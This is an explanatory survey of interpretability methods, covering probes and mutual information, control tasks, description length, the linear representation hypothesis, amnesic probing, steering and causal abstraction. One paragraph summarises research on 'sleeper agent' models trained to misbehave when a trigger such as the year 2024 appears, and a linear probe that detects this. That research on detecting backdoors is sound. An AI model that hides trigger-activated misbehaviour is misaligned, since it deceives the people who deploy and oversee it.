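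Explanatory faithfulness is a property of an interpretation and doesn't make the model more interpretable. For example, a complete copy of a network matches every activation but doesn't help anyone understand it. The definition also doesn't specify what "closely" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. That choice depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing safety requires a closer match than roughly steering the model. They also argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has. They treat the claim that people can understand the algorithms networks learn as a conjecture on which the whole field depends.

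### Where the user comes back in

Barbiero and colleagues claim that, given fixed premises, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that doesn't depend on the user. Researchers can then evaluate it by proof or calculation. User studies are for deciding which premises to adopt and how to present the model.

This conditional statement is correct, but most of the difficulty of interpretability is in its premises. The formula for concept alignment contains $c^h$, the user's own scores, and the only way to find out whether a loan officer considers one debt "riskier" than another is to ask her. Two officers may disagree, in which case the same model is aligned for one but not the other. The set of formulas that a user can reason about also depends on the user.

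The apartment experiments are a useful test, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed them for another purpose. Both of their models were linear formulas with inputs familiar to lay people. For a user who can reason about linear formulas, both satisfy the second and third symmetries, and concept alignment seems unproblematic. Yet people who saw the weights were much worse at predicting the output of the eight-input model than that of the two-input model. A designer could add a limit on the number of inputs, but would need evidence from people to set it. People also predicted the two-input model's output less well when they couldn't see its weights, so presentation mattered even when the function was the same.

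Inference equivariance has a similar difficulty because it treats a user as a fixed function. People learn, get tired and give different answers to the same question, so any measurement of $h$ is an estimate for particular people under particular conditions.

The textbook author Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. The position paper replies that three of its four symmetries refer to a human, so the definition can be universal and still allow for different users. This is a fair answer if "universal" means that everyone can use the same template. Murphy's point still applies to the result, since two researchers who fill in the template for different users can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either being wrong.

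None of these definitions seems to have been tested with people. Barceló and colleagues prove theorems, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's work is conceptual. The main experiments in *The Standard Interpretable Model* are on models, and a computer supplied even the "human" side of concept alignment. For the images with increasing amounts of red, the correct order came from how much red the researchers had added, and for the language models, software extracted the concepts from the text.

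Barbiero and colleagues list one claim that a user study could refute, namely that people can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs or change it as they intend. A researcher could build several equally accurate models that violate the three constraints to different degrees, collect concept scores from one group of people, and have a second group predict the models' outputs before and after a concept changes. If the violations don't predict the second group's errors better than a simple count of the inputs does, the constraints are just another proxy for interpretability.

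## Testing whether a network state carries information

Someone can predict a model's outputs without knowing what any state inside it stands for, so claims about representation need their own tests. Baker and colleagues group concepts of representation into three levels, depending on which of their four aspects a state must have: information, usefulness, a usable format or actual use. The face-sensitive region of the brain called the fusiform face area can illustrate all three:

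| Level | What counts as a representation | Evidence from the face area |
|---|---|---|
| 1: information | Any state that depends statistically on something in the world | Its activity differs between faces and other objects |
| 2: usable | A state with information relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could read | A simple decoder can tell faces from other objects using this activity |
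| 3: used | A state that affects what the system does | Stimulating the area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition |

A network state can meet one requirement of Level 2 without meeting the other. For example, a rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, but this information is useless for finding food unless the rat can climb out.

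At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody used a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers who write "represents" may believe more than their experiments tested.

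### What the first level can and cannot answer

Level 1 is enough to test whether a state depends on a property at all, and how this dependence differs between layers. Engineers can also use it to compare how much irrelevant information states contain, without first deciding which states count as representations.

Testing whether a network state carries information cannot identify errors. A person who puts on glasses that flip the visual field will reach to the wrong side of an object, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where it is. But their internal states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.

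Level 1 also doesn't assign a state a single content. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and their activity carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, so at this level they represent all three. Level 1 also has trouble with imagined scenes, because nothing in the world exists for the state to depend on. The concept is very permissive too, since even green leaves carry information about past sunlight. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by a group of neuroscientists, philosophers and others, points out that such correlations are easy to find, even between early sensory areas and an animal's choices. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore makes carrying information only the first of three criteria for representation.

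### Mutual information and a probe's loss

The usual measure of how much information a state carries is mutual information. It starts from entropy, which Heap and colleagues used to measure the variety of tokens that a unit responds to. Applied to a property $T$, the same formula gives $H(T)$, the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state. If half the nouns in a collection are singular and half plural, grammatical number has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90 per cent are singular, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because "singular" is already a good guess. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the state $R$. Mutual information is the difference:

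$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) divide this by $H(T)$ to get a score from 0 to 1, which they call sensitivity. A score of 1 means the property can be read from the state without error.

Researchers can't calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because they don't know the true probability of "plural" for every possible state. They can train a probe that estimates these probabilities. Its loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$, where $q(t \mid r)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer $t$ when it receives the state $r$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the expected loss into two parts:

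$$\text{loss} = H(T \mid R) + \text{penalty for wrong probabilities}$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as $H(T \mid R)$, and subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \text{loss}$$

Suppose a researcher collects sentences in which half the subjects are singular and half plural, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Her probe assigns the correct answer a probability of about 84 per cent on each sentence, so its expected loss is $-\log_2 0.84$, or 0.25 bits. The state therefore carries at least 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The remaining 0.25 bits may be missing from the state, or the probe may not have extracted them. Another probe with a loss of 1.3 bits would give a lower bound of −0.3 bits, which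 is true but useless because mutual information is never negative, so a probe's poor performance is not evidence that the state lacks information.

The researcher has to measure the loss on sentences she didn't use to train the probe, since a probe can memorise its training examples. The loss measured on a limited number of test sentences is only an estimate of the expected loss.

Mutual information depends on the collection of inputs as well as on the state. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the study are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour carries full information about ripeness. Likewise, if every plural noun in the researcher's sentences ends in "s" and no singular noun does, a state that records only the last letter passes her test for number. She could distinguish number from spelling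 by adding words like "children" and "bus", or by measuring how much information the state provides about number among words with the same ending.

### Why a perfect probe would be uninformative

A network computes its states from the sentence and has no other source of information about it. Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality: processing can lose information about a property but can't add any. For a sentence $S$,

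$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never produces the same states for two different sentences. This is plausible because even randomly drawn lists of real numbers would almost never coincide, though computers store numbers with limited precision, so matches are possible. Under this assumption, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the states. Recovering it is also processing, so the states must carry at least as much information as the sentence. They also carry at most as much, so the two amounts are equal.

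The same argument applies to a network with random weights, as long as it also gives different sentences different states. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result for a trained and an untrained network, and would measure how well English sentences determine the property.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that a state encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. In terms of mutual information there is no difference, and the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Still, they recommend studying how easy the information is to extract instead of continuing to estimate mutual information. They think ease of extraction is what many people who preferred simple probes had in mind.

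Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. For eleven languages, they trained probes to identify parts of speech from a multilingual version of BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The losses were 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT's states carry at least 3.38 bits, or 94 per cent of the total. In Turkish, the losses were 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. By the argument above, BERT's states still carry at least as much information as fastText's numbers, because anyone who can recover the word from BERT's state can look up its fastText numbers. The higher loss means that the probe on BERT was further from perfect. Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference, so comparisons between networks or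 layers are less secure than the individual results.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They used ELMo, an early language model, and text labelled with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random, keeping each label about as common as in the real part-of-speech task. If "love" got the adverb label, every "love" in the text was labelled an adverb. No word's label can be worked out from the others, so the probe has to memorise each one. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

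These were the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at tagging parts of speech, but 21.6 points more accurate at learning random labels. Its high tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden units to 10 barely lowered its tagging accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

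Hewitt and Liang also tested linear probes on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings:

| State | Part of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that the two may get their accuracy from different information. A word's identity is a good clue to its part of speech and is easier to recover from the untrained network, so probes on that network may rely on it more. Probes on the second layer would then have to rely more on something ELMo learned.

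This use of selectivity reveals a weakness in the measure, which is that the control score depends on the state as well as the probe. Subtracting the columns gives control accuracies of 75.7, 71.2 and 65.2 per cent for the same kind of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. Its own method, which gives the task to a language model through a prompt, was 74.48 per cent accurate on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word, so any state that identifies the word contains everything needed to find the label, even though random labels were meant to guarantee that the state contains nothing about the control task.

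Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task isn't much like language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn words. Their objection is fair if the aim is to find as much information as possible, but a researcher who wants to learn what ELMo contributes needs to know whether the probe could have reached its score from a list of words.

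### Description length

A control task compares final accuracies, which don't show that a large probe may have needed many examples to reach a high accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. The total includes the bits needed to learn the probe, so it is low if a simple probe, or one trained on few examples, can read the property from the states.

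One way to calculate the total is to send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each batch. In another invented case, there are 1,000 nouns, half singular and half plural. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to send because no probe has been trained yet. With state A, the probe's loss is 0.2 bits per label for the remaining 900. With state B, its loss is 0.8 bits per label for the next 400 and 0.2 bits for the last 500.

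$$\text{A: } 100 + 900 \times 0.2 = 280 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{B: } 100 + 400 \times 0.8 + 500 \times 0.2 = 520 \text{ bits}$$

The two probes end up equally good, so an ordinary test with enough training data would find no difference. But the description lengths show that number is much easier to learn from state A.

Random labels should have a long description even if a large probe eventually memorises them, since learning one word's label doesn't help predict another's. Voita and Titov argue that researchers therefore don't have to tune the probe's size, although they do with control tasks. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that giving their probes fewer training sentences made them more selective for parts of speech, presumably because real grammatical categories take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary ones. They also cite Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who had found that a trained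 network clearly outperformed an untrained one only when the probe had little training data.

The number of bits still depends on the kind of probe, the number of examples and how the probe's complexity is measured. Researchers can use it to compare two states under the same procedure, but they usually can't compare figures from different papers.

### Information for a particular reader

Pimentel and colleagues knew of no formal definition of ease of extraction, with one possible exception, a definition that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. It limits which probes are allowed. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest expected loss that a member of the family can reach without seeing the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest it can reach with the state. The usable information is

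$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

If the family contains every possible probe, this is ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can give a very different result. Under the bank's rule, a loan application goes to a reviewer if the customer is new or the loan is large, but not both. Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, one for each of these facts, and that all four combinations are equally common. The state determines whether there will be a review, so it carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. But a linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no such sum fits the "not both" part. Its best prediction is a probability of 50 per cent for every case, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits.

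Suppose the next layer computes the rule and stores the answer in one unit. A linear probe can read that unit, so the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. The total information hasn't increased, so the rise is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Baker and colleagues describe the brain's processing of retinal signals in the same way.

This definition also makes the random baseline informative again. A trained and an untrained network may carry the same total information about number, but a linear probe may extract far more of it from the trained one. A probe's loss still gives only a lower bound on the information its family can extract, but for linear probes, standard training methods reliably find the best one if there is enough data.

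The drawback is that the answer is always relative to a reader. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for people who have the key and the means to decrypt it. The claim "This layer represents number" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the reader, as in "This layer has 0.6 bits of linearly usable information about number."

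### What a linear probe assumes

A researcher who uses a linear probe to find out what information a network can use assumes that the network's later layers read the state in a similar way. This is partly true of transformers. Each block begins by multiplying the state by weight matrices, so its units can pick up weighted sums just as a linear probe does. But the blocks then apply nonlinear functions, so they can compute the bank's rule from two separate facts even though a linear probe can't. Linear probes may therefore underestimate what the network could use. Baker and colleagues point out that they can also overestimate it, at least in brains, where a cell typically receives signals from only a small fraction of the others and so can't form every possible sum.

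Many researchers justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues state it as the claim that a concept can correspond to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection of a state $h$ onto this direction, $\phi^\top h$, approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the state changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts are best represented this way, and a state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. In the weak version, some concepts are represented this way, but not necessarily all.

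In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues support the weak version with evidence that linear probes succeed across many models and that adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour. Against the strong version, they cite studies from 2023 to 2026 that found nonlinear interactions between features and features spread over several interacting subspaces. In one 2026 study, Wurgaft and colleagues changed models' behaviour by moving the models' states along curved surfaces, because some concepts seem to fit these better than straight lines. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

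A successful linear probe is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem. Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear probe can identify Wednesday perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. But no single direction corresponds to "one day later", since the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. And no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so a linear probe for that group would fail even though the state identifies every day.

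Allowing more complex probes would solve this problem but bring back the earlier one. Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that even a randomly initialised network can be matched to an algorithm the researcher chooses, if the mapping from states to variables can be complex enough. Barez and colleagues recommend starting with simple probes, comparing them with probes on random states and control tasks, and repeating the test with different random seeds and data splits. They advise particular caution if only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

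The assumption about later layers matters less when a probe is used to monitor a model, because the probe needs only readable information, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. The researchers took a model's average state after "yes" in answer to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted its average state after "no". Projecting new states onto this direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although none of the examples used to find the direction contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. The researchers suspected that the method worked so well because the trigger changed the model's states a great deal, so it may do worse on bad behaviour that researchers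 did not train into the model.

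## Testing whether the network uses the information

A researcher needs an intervention to find out whether later layers use the information a probe can read from a state. Probing and intervention can give completely different results, even in a network with only two units.

Suppose a network classifies the subject of each sentence as singular or plural, and half the subjects are plural. Unit A is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, but has the wrong value for 10 per cent of sentences. Unit B always has the right value. The output copies A and does not depend on B, so the network is right 90 per cent of the time. An error rate of 10 per cent leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so A carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about whether the subject is plural.

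| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Information about number | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of a probe on this unit | 90% | 100% |
| Network's accuracy after coin flips replace the unit's values | 50% | 90% |

Randomising A reduces the network to guessing, while randomising B changes nothing, so the network uses A and not B. A researcher who relied on probes would still pick B as the unit that represents number, because B carries more information about it.

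### Harding's test for use

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can at least in principle misrepresent the property. She treats these three criteria as components that different philosophical theories can share. A pattern meets the first criterion if a probe's loss on new inputs is below some threshold.

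For the second criterion, she divides the network at one layer. The upstream part turns an input into a state $h$, and the downstream part turns $h$ into an output. For a given input, the network uses the information if removing only that information from $h$ makes the output worse by the task's measure.

Nobody knows how the later layers read the property. Researchers can list every multiplication these layers perform, but the list doesn't show where they use number. Harding therefore uses a set of probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers could plausibly read the property. Each probe has to be successful and resemble the later layers in relevant ways. In a later version of the paper, Harding suggests two constraints that evidence could overturn. The probes should be linear, and none should be larger than its level of success requires. She leaves open exactly which probes belong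 in the set.

An intervention $a$ satisfies the ablate condition if it makes every successful probe $g$ in the set less certain about the property:

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probe's probabilities. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 84 per cent before the intervention and 60 per cent afterwards, $H$ rises from 0.63 to 0.97 bits.

The control condition is about everything else in the state. For every other property $Y$, the intervention must leave the predictions of the successful probes $g_Y$ almost unchanged:

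$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a probe's predictions before and after the intervention, which is 0 if the predictions are the same. Harding illustrates the need for this condition with a sentence whose verb is missing, "The man with the children … at us". BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose an intervention meant to erase number removes this preference, but also damages the information about which words belong together. The later layers may then have failed to choose the right verb because they could no longer connect it to "man", so the experiment wouldn't show that BERT uses number.

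If an intervention satisfies both conditions and the output gets worse, the network uses the information.

The two-unit network shows why the ablate condition has to cover every plausible probe. A probe trained on both units would rely entirely on B, because B is always right. An intervention that disrupts only this probe would leave A intact, so accuracy would stay at 90 per cent and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about number. Adding a probe that reads A prevents this mistake only if that probe counts as successful. Its loss is 0.469 bits, so a threshold of 0.3 bits would exclude it.

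Strictly speaking, coin flips don't satisfy the ablate condition either. A probe on A assigns 90 per cent probability to its answer whether A's value is real or random. Setting A to 0.5 would make the probe's output uncertain, and the network would then give the same answer every time and be right for half the sentences. But A never has the value 0.5 in normal operation.

Harding's criterion also requires the output to get worse, so it can miss information that a network uses badly. If the output reversed A instead of copying it, the network would be right only 10 per cent of the time, and randomising A would raise its accuracy to 50 per cent. A clearly determines what this network does, though Harding could reply that the network doesn't use A to perform its task. Yetman (2025) makes a similar point in *Representation in large language models*, using the example of someone who reliably fails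 because they consistently align a map of Toronto the wrong way round. He prefers to ask whether a state plays a causal role in the system's robust behaviour with respect to a feature. He also objects to tying representation to a single task, since having the map helps to explain trips between any two places in the city. These points give experimenters a reason to measure any change in the output, not only a loss of accuracy, and to try more than one task.

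### Information that BERT could do without

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had already run this kind of experiment on BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's states, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered states to BERT's final step, which predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

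BERT's states have 768 dimensions, and it predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal. The other results were:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
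| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information didn't hurt BERT's word prediction. It also hardly changed the probabilities that BERT gave to different words, so BERT wasn't using the information in a way that didn't help either.

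This result applies to one layer and one way of using BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Word accuracy was as high as 94 per cent because BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. It fell to 56.9 when they removed information about phrase starts and to 56.2 when they removed information about phrase ends. The corresponding random removals left it at 57.5 and 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting a hidden word from its context.

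The researchers found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing the property mattered. With six properties, though, they could have detected only a very strong correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a readable property can be unused at a given layer.

The first row of the table is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and removing random ones did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. This restored accuracy to 93 per cent or more for the other properties but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so the removal must have deleted other information too.

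Harding has two objections to this way of removing information. First, it only works against linear probes, so a nonlinear probe can still recover the property. Second, it makes the linear probes as uncertain as possible, although the ablate condition only requires them to become less certain, so it is likely to violate the control condition.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Removing the directions a probe relies on makes sense only if the network uses those directions. The network may not use them, because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept changes the state.

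Suppose the first number in a state is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it isn't, plus some random noise, and the second number is only that same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so it reads along the direction (1, −1). But the average difference between states with and without the concept is (1, 0), because the second number doesn't depend on the concept. Adding (1, 0) to a state therefore imitates the concept, while adding (1, −1) would also lower the second number.

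Adding a direction to a state to push a model's output towards a concept is called steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average states with and without the concept, $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within each of the two groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects for this variation and in the example gives a direction close to (1, −1). As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches that of the plain mean difference, (1, 0).

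Sadeghi and Becker tested three language models on the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. Stronger steering usually has more effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases.

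The size of the difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect on the answers. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56 per cent more effective than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering. They tested only single directions in three models, but their results are a good reason to test a probe's direction before reusing it for steering. The results also mean that a network may use a concept even if changing a state along the probe's direction has no effect.

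Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the network normally relies on it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts Freiesleben's definition of representation, which requires more than steering. By this definition, part of a model represents a concept if that part becomes active when the concept appears and if changing it alters the concept's role in the prediction. The paper's steering results on Llama 3.1 depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

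### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding's test covers one property at a time, but researchers may instead want to know whether a network follows a particular series of steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory for this purpose. It compares studying a neural network to studying the weather or an economy, which also consist of huge numbers of small interacting parts. The paper aims to keep researchers from explaining a network in ways that have nothing to do with how it works.

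The basic test swaps internal states between inputs. Take the loan network described earlier, whose first unit computes "new or large, or both" and whose second computes "both". It triggers a review if the first is 1 and the second is 0. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on one application, for example a new customer who wants a small loan, but give the second unit the value it has for another application, a new customer who wants a large loan. The second unit changes from 0 to 1, and the network no longer triggers a review.
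2. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. An algorithm with the same two steps as the network also switches to "no review".
3. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the two outputs agree. The share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Without swaps, a rival algorithm with the steps "new but not large" and "large but not new" gives the same outputs as the network. But its second step is false for both of these applications, so the swap changes nothing and the algorithm still predicts a review. If a researcher matches this step to the network's second unit and tries all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the algorithm gives the same output as the network on 10 of them, a score of 62.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the right algorithm.

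In larger networks, a step of the algorithm rarely corresponds to a few specific units. Researchers therefore use an invertible alignment map, which converts a layer's state into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between inputs and convert the result back into an ordinary state. In distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's, then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, though the theory doesn't require this.

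### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes meaningless if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that each layer gives different inputs different states and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that would produce it. The proof also assumes that one could in principle list all the inputs and that the layers have enough room for the algorithm's steps.

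The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input puts the network in a different state, so the map can assign that state whatever values the algorithm would have computed. When a swap produces a new combination of values, the map can convert it into a state that makes the network give the algorithm's output. The researcher may therefore have built the algorithm into the map, so passing the test doesn't show that the network runs it.

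This result doesn't apply to the small loan network. Its two units have the same values for a new customer with a small loan as for an existing customer with a large one, so no map can recover which customer it was, and the rival algorithm can't reach 100 per cent. Larger networks probably discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly produce different internal values for different inputs, if we ignore rounding.

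They also tested whether maps like this can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer from the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm could be aligned with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, with 100 per cent accuracy. It could also be aligned, though less well, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

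In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind, with the inputs either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps worked much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which looked like evidence about where it does the comparison. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers vanished. However, one of the proposed algorithms stayed near 50 per cent even with a nonlinear map. The researchers suspect that this map was too small, so a perfect match can exist but be hard to learn.

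Sutter and colleagues discuss several ways to restrict the map:

| Restriction | In its favour | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps | As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's score rose with the model's own accuracy | It assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and the map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy |
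| Weigh the score against the map's complexity | Simpler maps were enough for a perfect match later in training | No principle determines how much complexity a given score justifies |
| Test the map on a different kind of input | With names that hadn't appeared in the map's training, its score was low | Researchers have to decide how different the new inputs should be |

The debate about how powerful a probe may be has returned with interventions, which don't settle it because a powerful map can supply computation the network lacks, just as a powerful probe can. The random baseline helps here too, because if the same kind of map scores 100 per cent on an untrained network, the same score on the trained network is no evidence of what that network has learned.

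Even with a restricted map, an algorithm with a perfect score may not be the only one that fits. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues aligned many different algorithms with the same network.

### Damage to other information and unusual states

No experiment can fully meet Harding's control condition, because nobody can list every other property that a state carries information about. She recommends training probes for many properties that might explain the output, which takes little compute. She also suggests keeping the intervention as small as possible and comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

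Interventions can also produce states that never occur naturally. In the loan network, an intervention could give the second unit its value for a new customer who wants a large loan while the network processes an application from an existing customer who wants a small one. The second unit would then indicate that the customer is new and wants a large loan, while the first would indicate that neither is true. No real application produces this combination, so the network's output is poor evidence of how it handles real applications. Steering can push a state even further from normal. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes how Anthropic's researchers set a unit for "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value. When they then asked Claude 3 Sonnet the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, it recommended walking across the bridge.

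Swapping the whole state of a layer avoids impossible combinations, but it also swaps everything else the state contains, so the result is informative only if the two inputs differ in a single property. Harding points out that such pairs are easy to construct in simple cases, for example by changing the gender of a pronoun, but much harder to find in general. The researcher also has to assume that the network correctly represented the property for the input that produced the state.

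Finally, a network may have a back-up. Suppose the two-unit network normally uses A but switches to B whenever A has an unusual value. Setting A to 0.5 would then raise the accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent, and a researcher who expected it to fall would conclude that the network doesn't use A. Having more layers after the intervention creates more chances for such compensation, and for an unusual state to have strange effects. Harding suggests converting the state after each later layer into a prediction of the next word, so that researchers can see the intervention's effect before other layers hide it. She leaves testing how well this works to future experiments.

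## What a state stands for and when it is wrong

An intervention can show that a network uses a state, but not what the state stands for. The brain's face-sensitive area illustrates the difficulty. Baker and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that an electrical outlet that looks like a face causes exactly the same activity in this area as a real face, although the study that supplied their pictures found a difference. The activity is wrong about the outlet if it stands for "face", but right if it stands for "face or face-like object". It carries more information about the second property because it tracks it perfectly. If information alone determines content, the activity therefore stands for "face or face-like object" and is never wrong.

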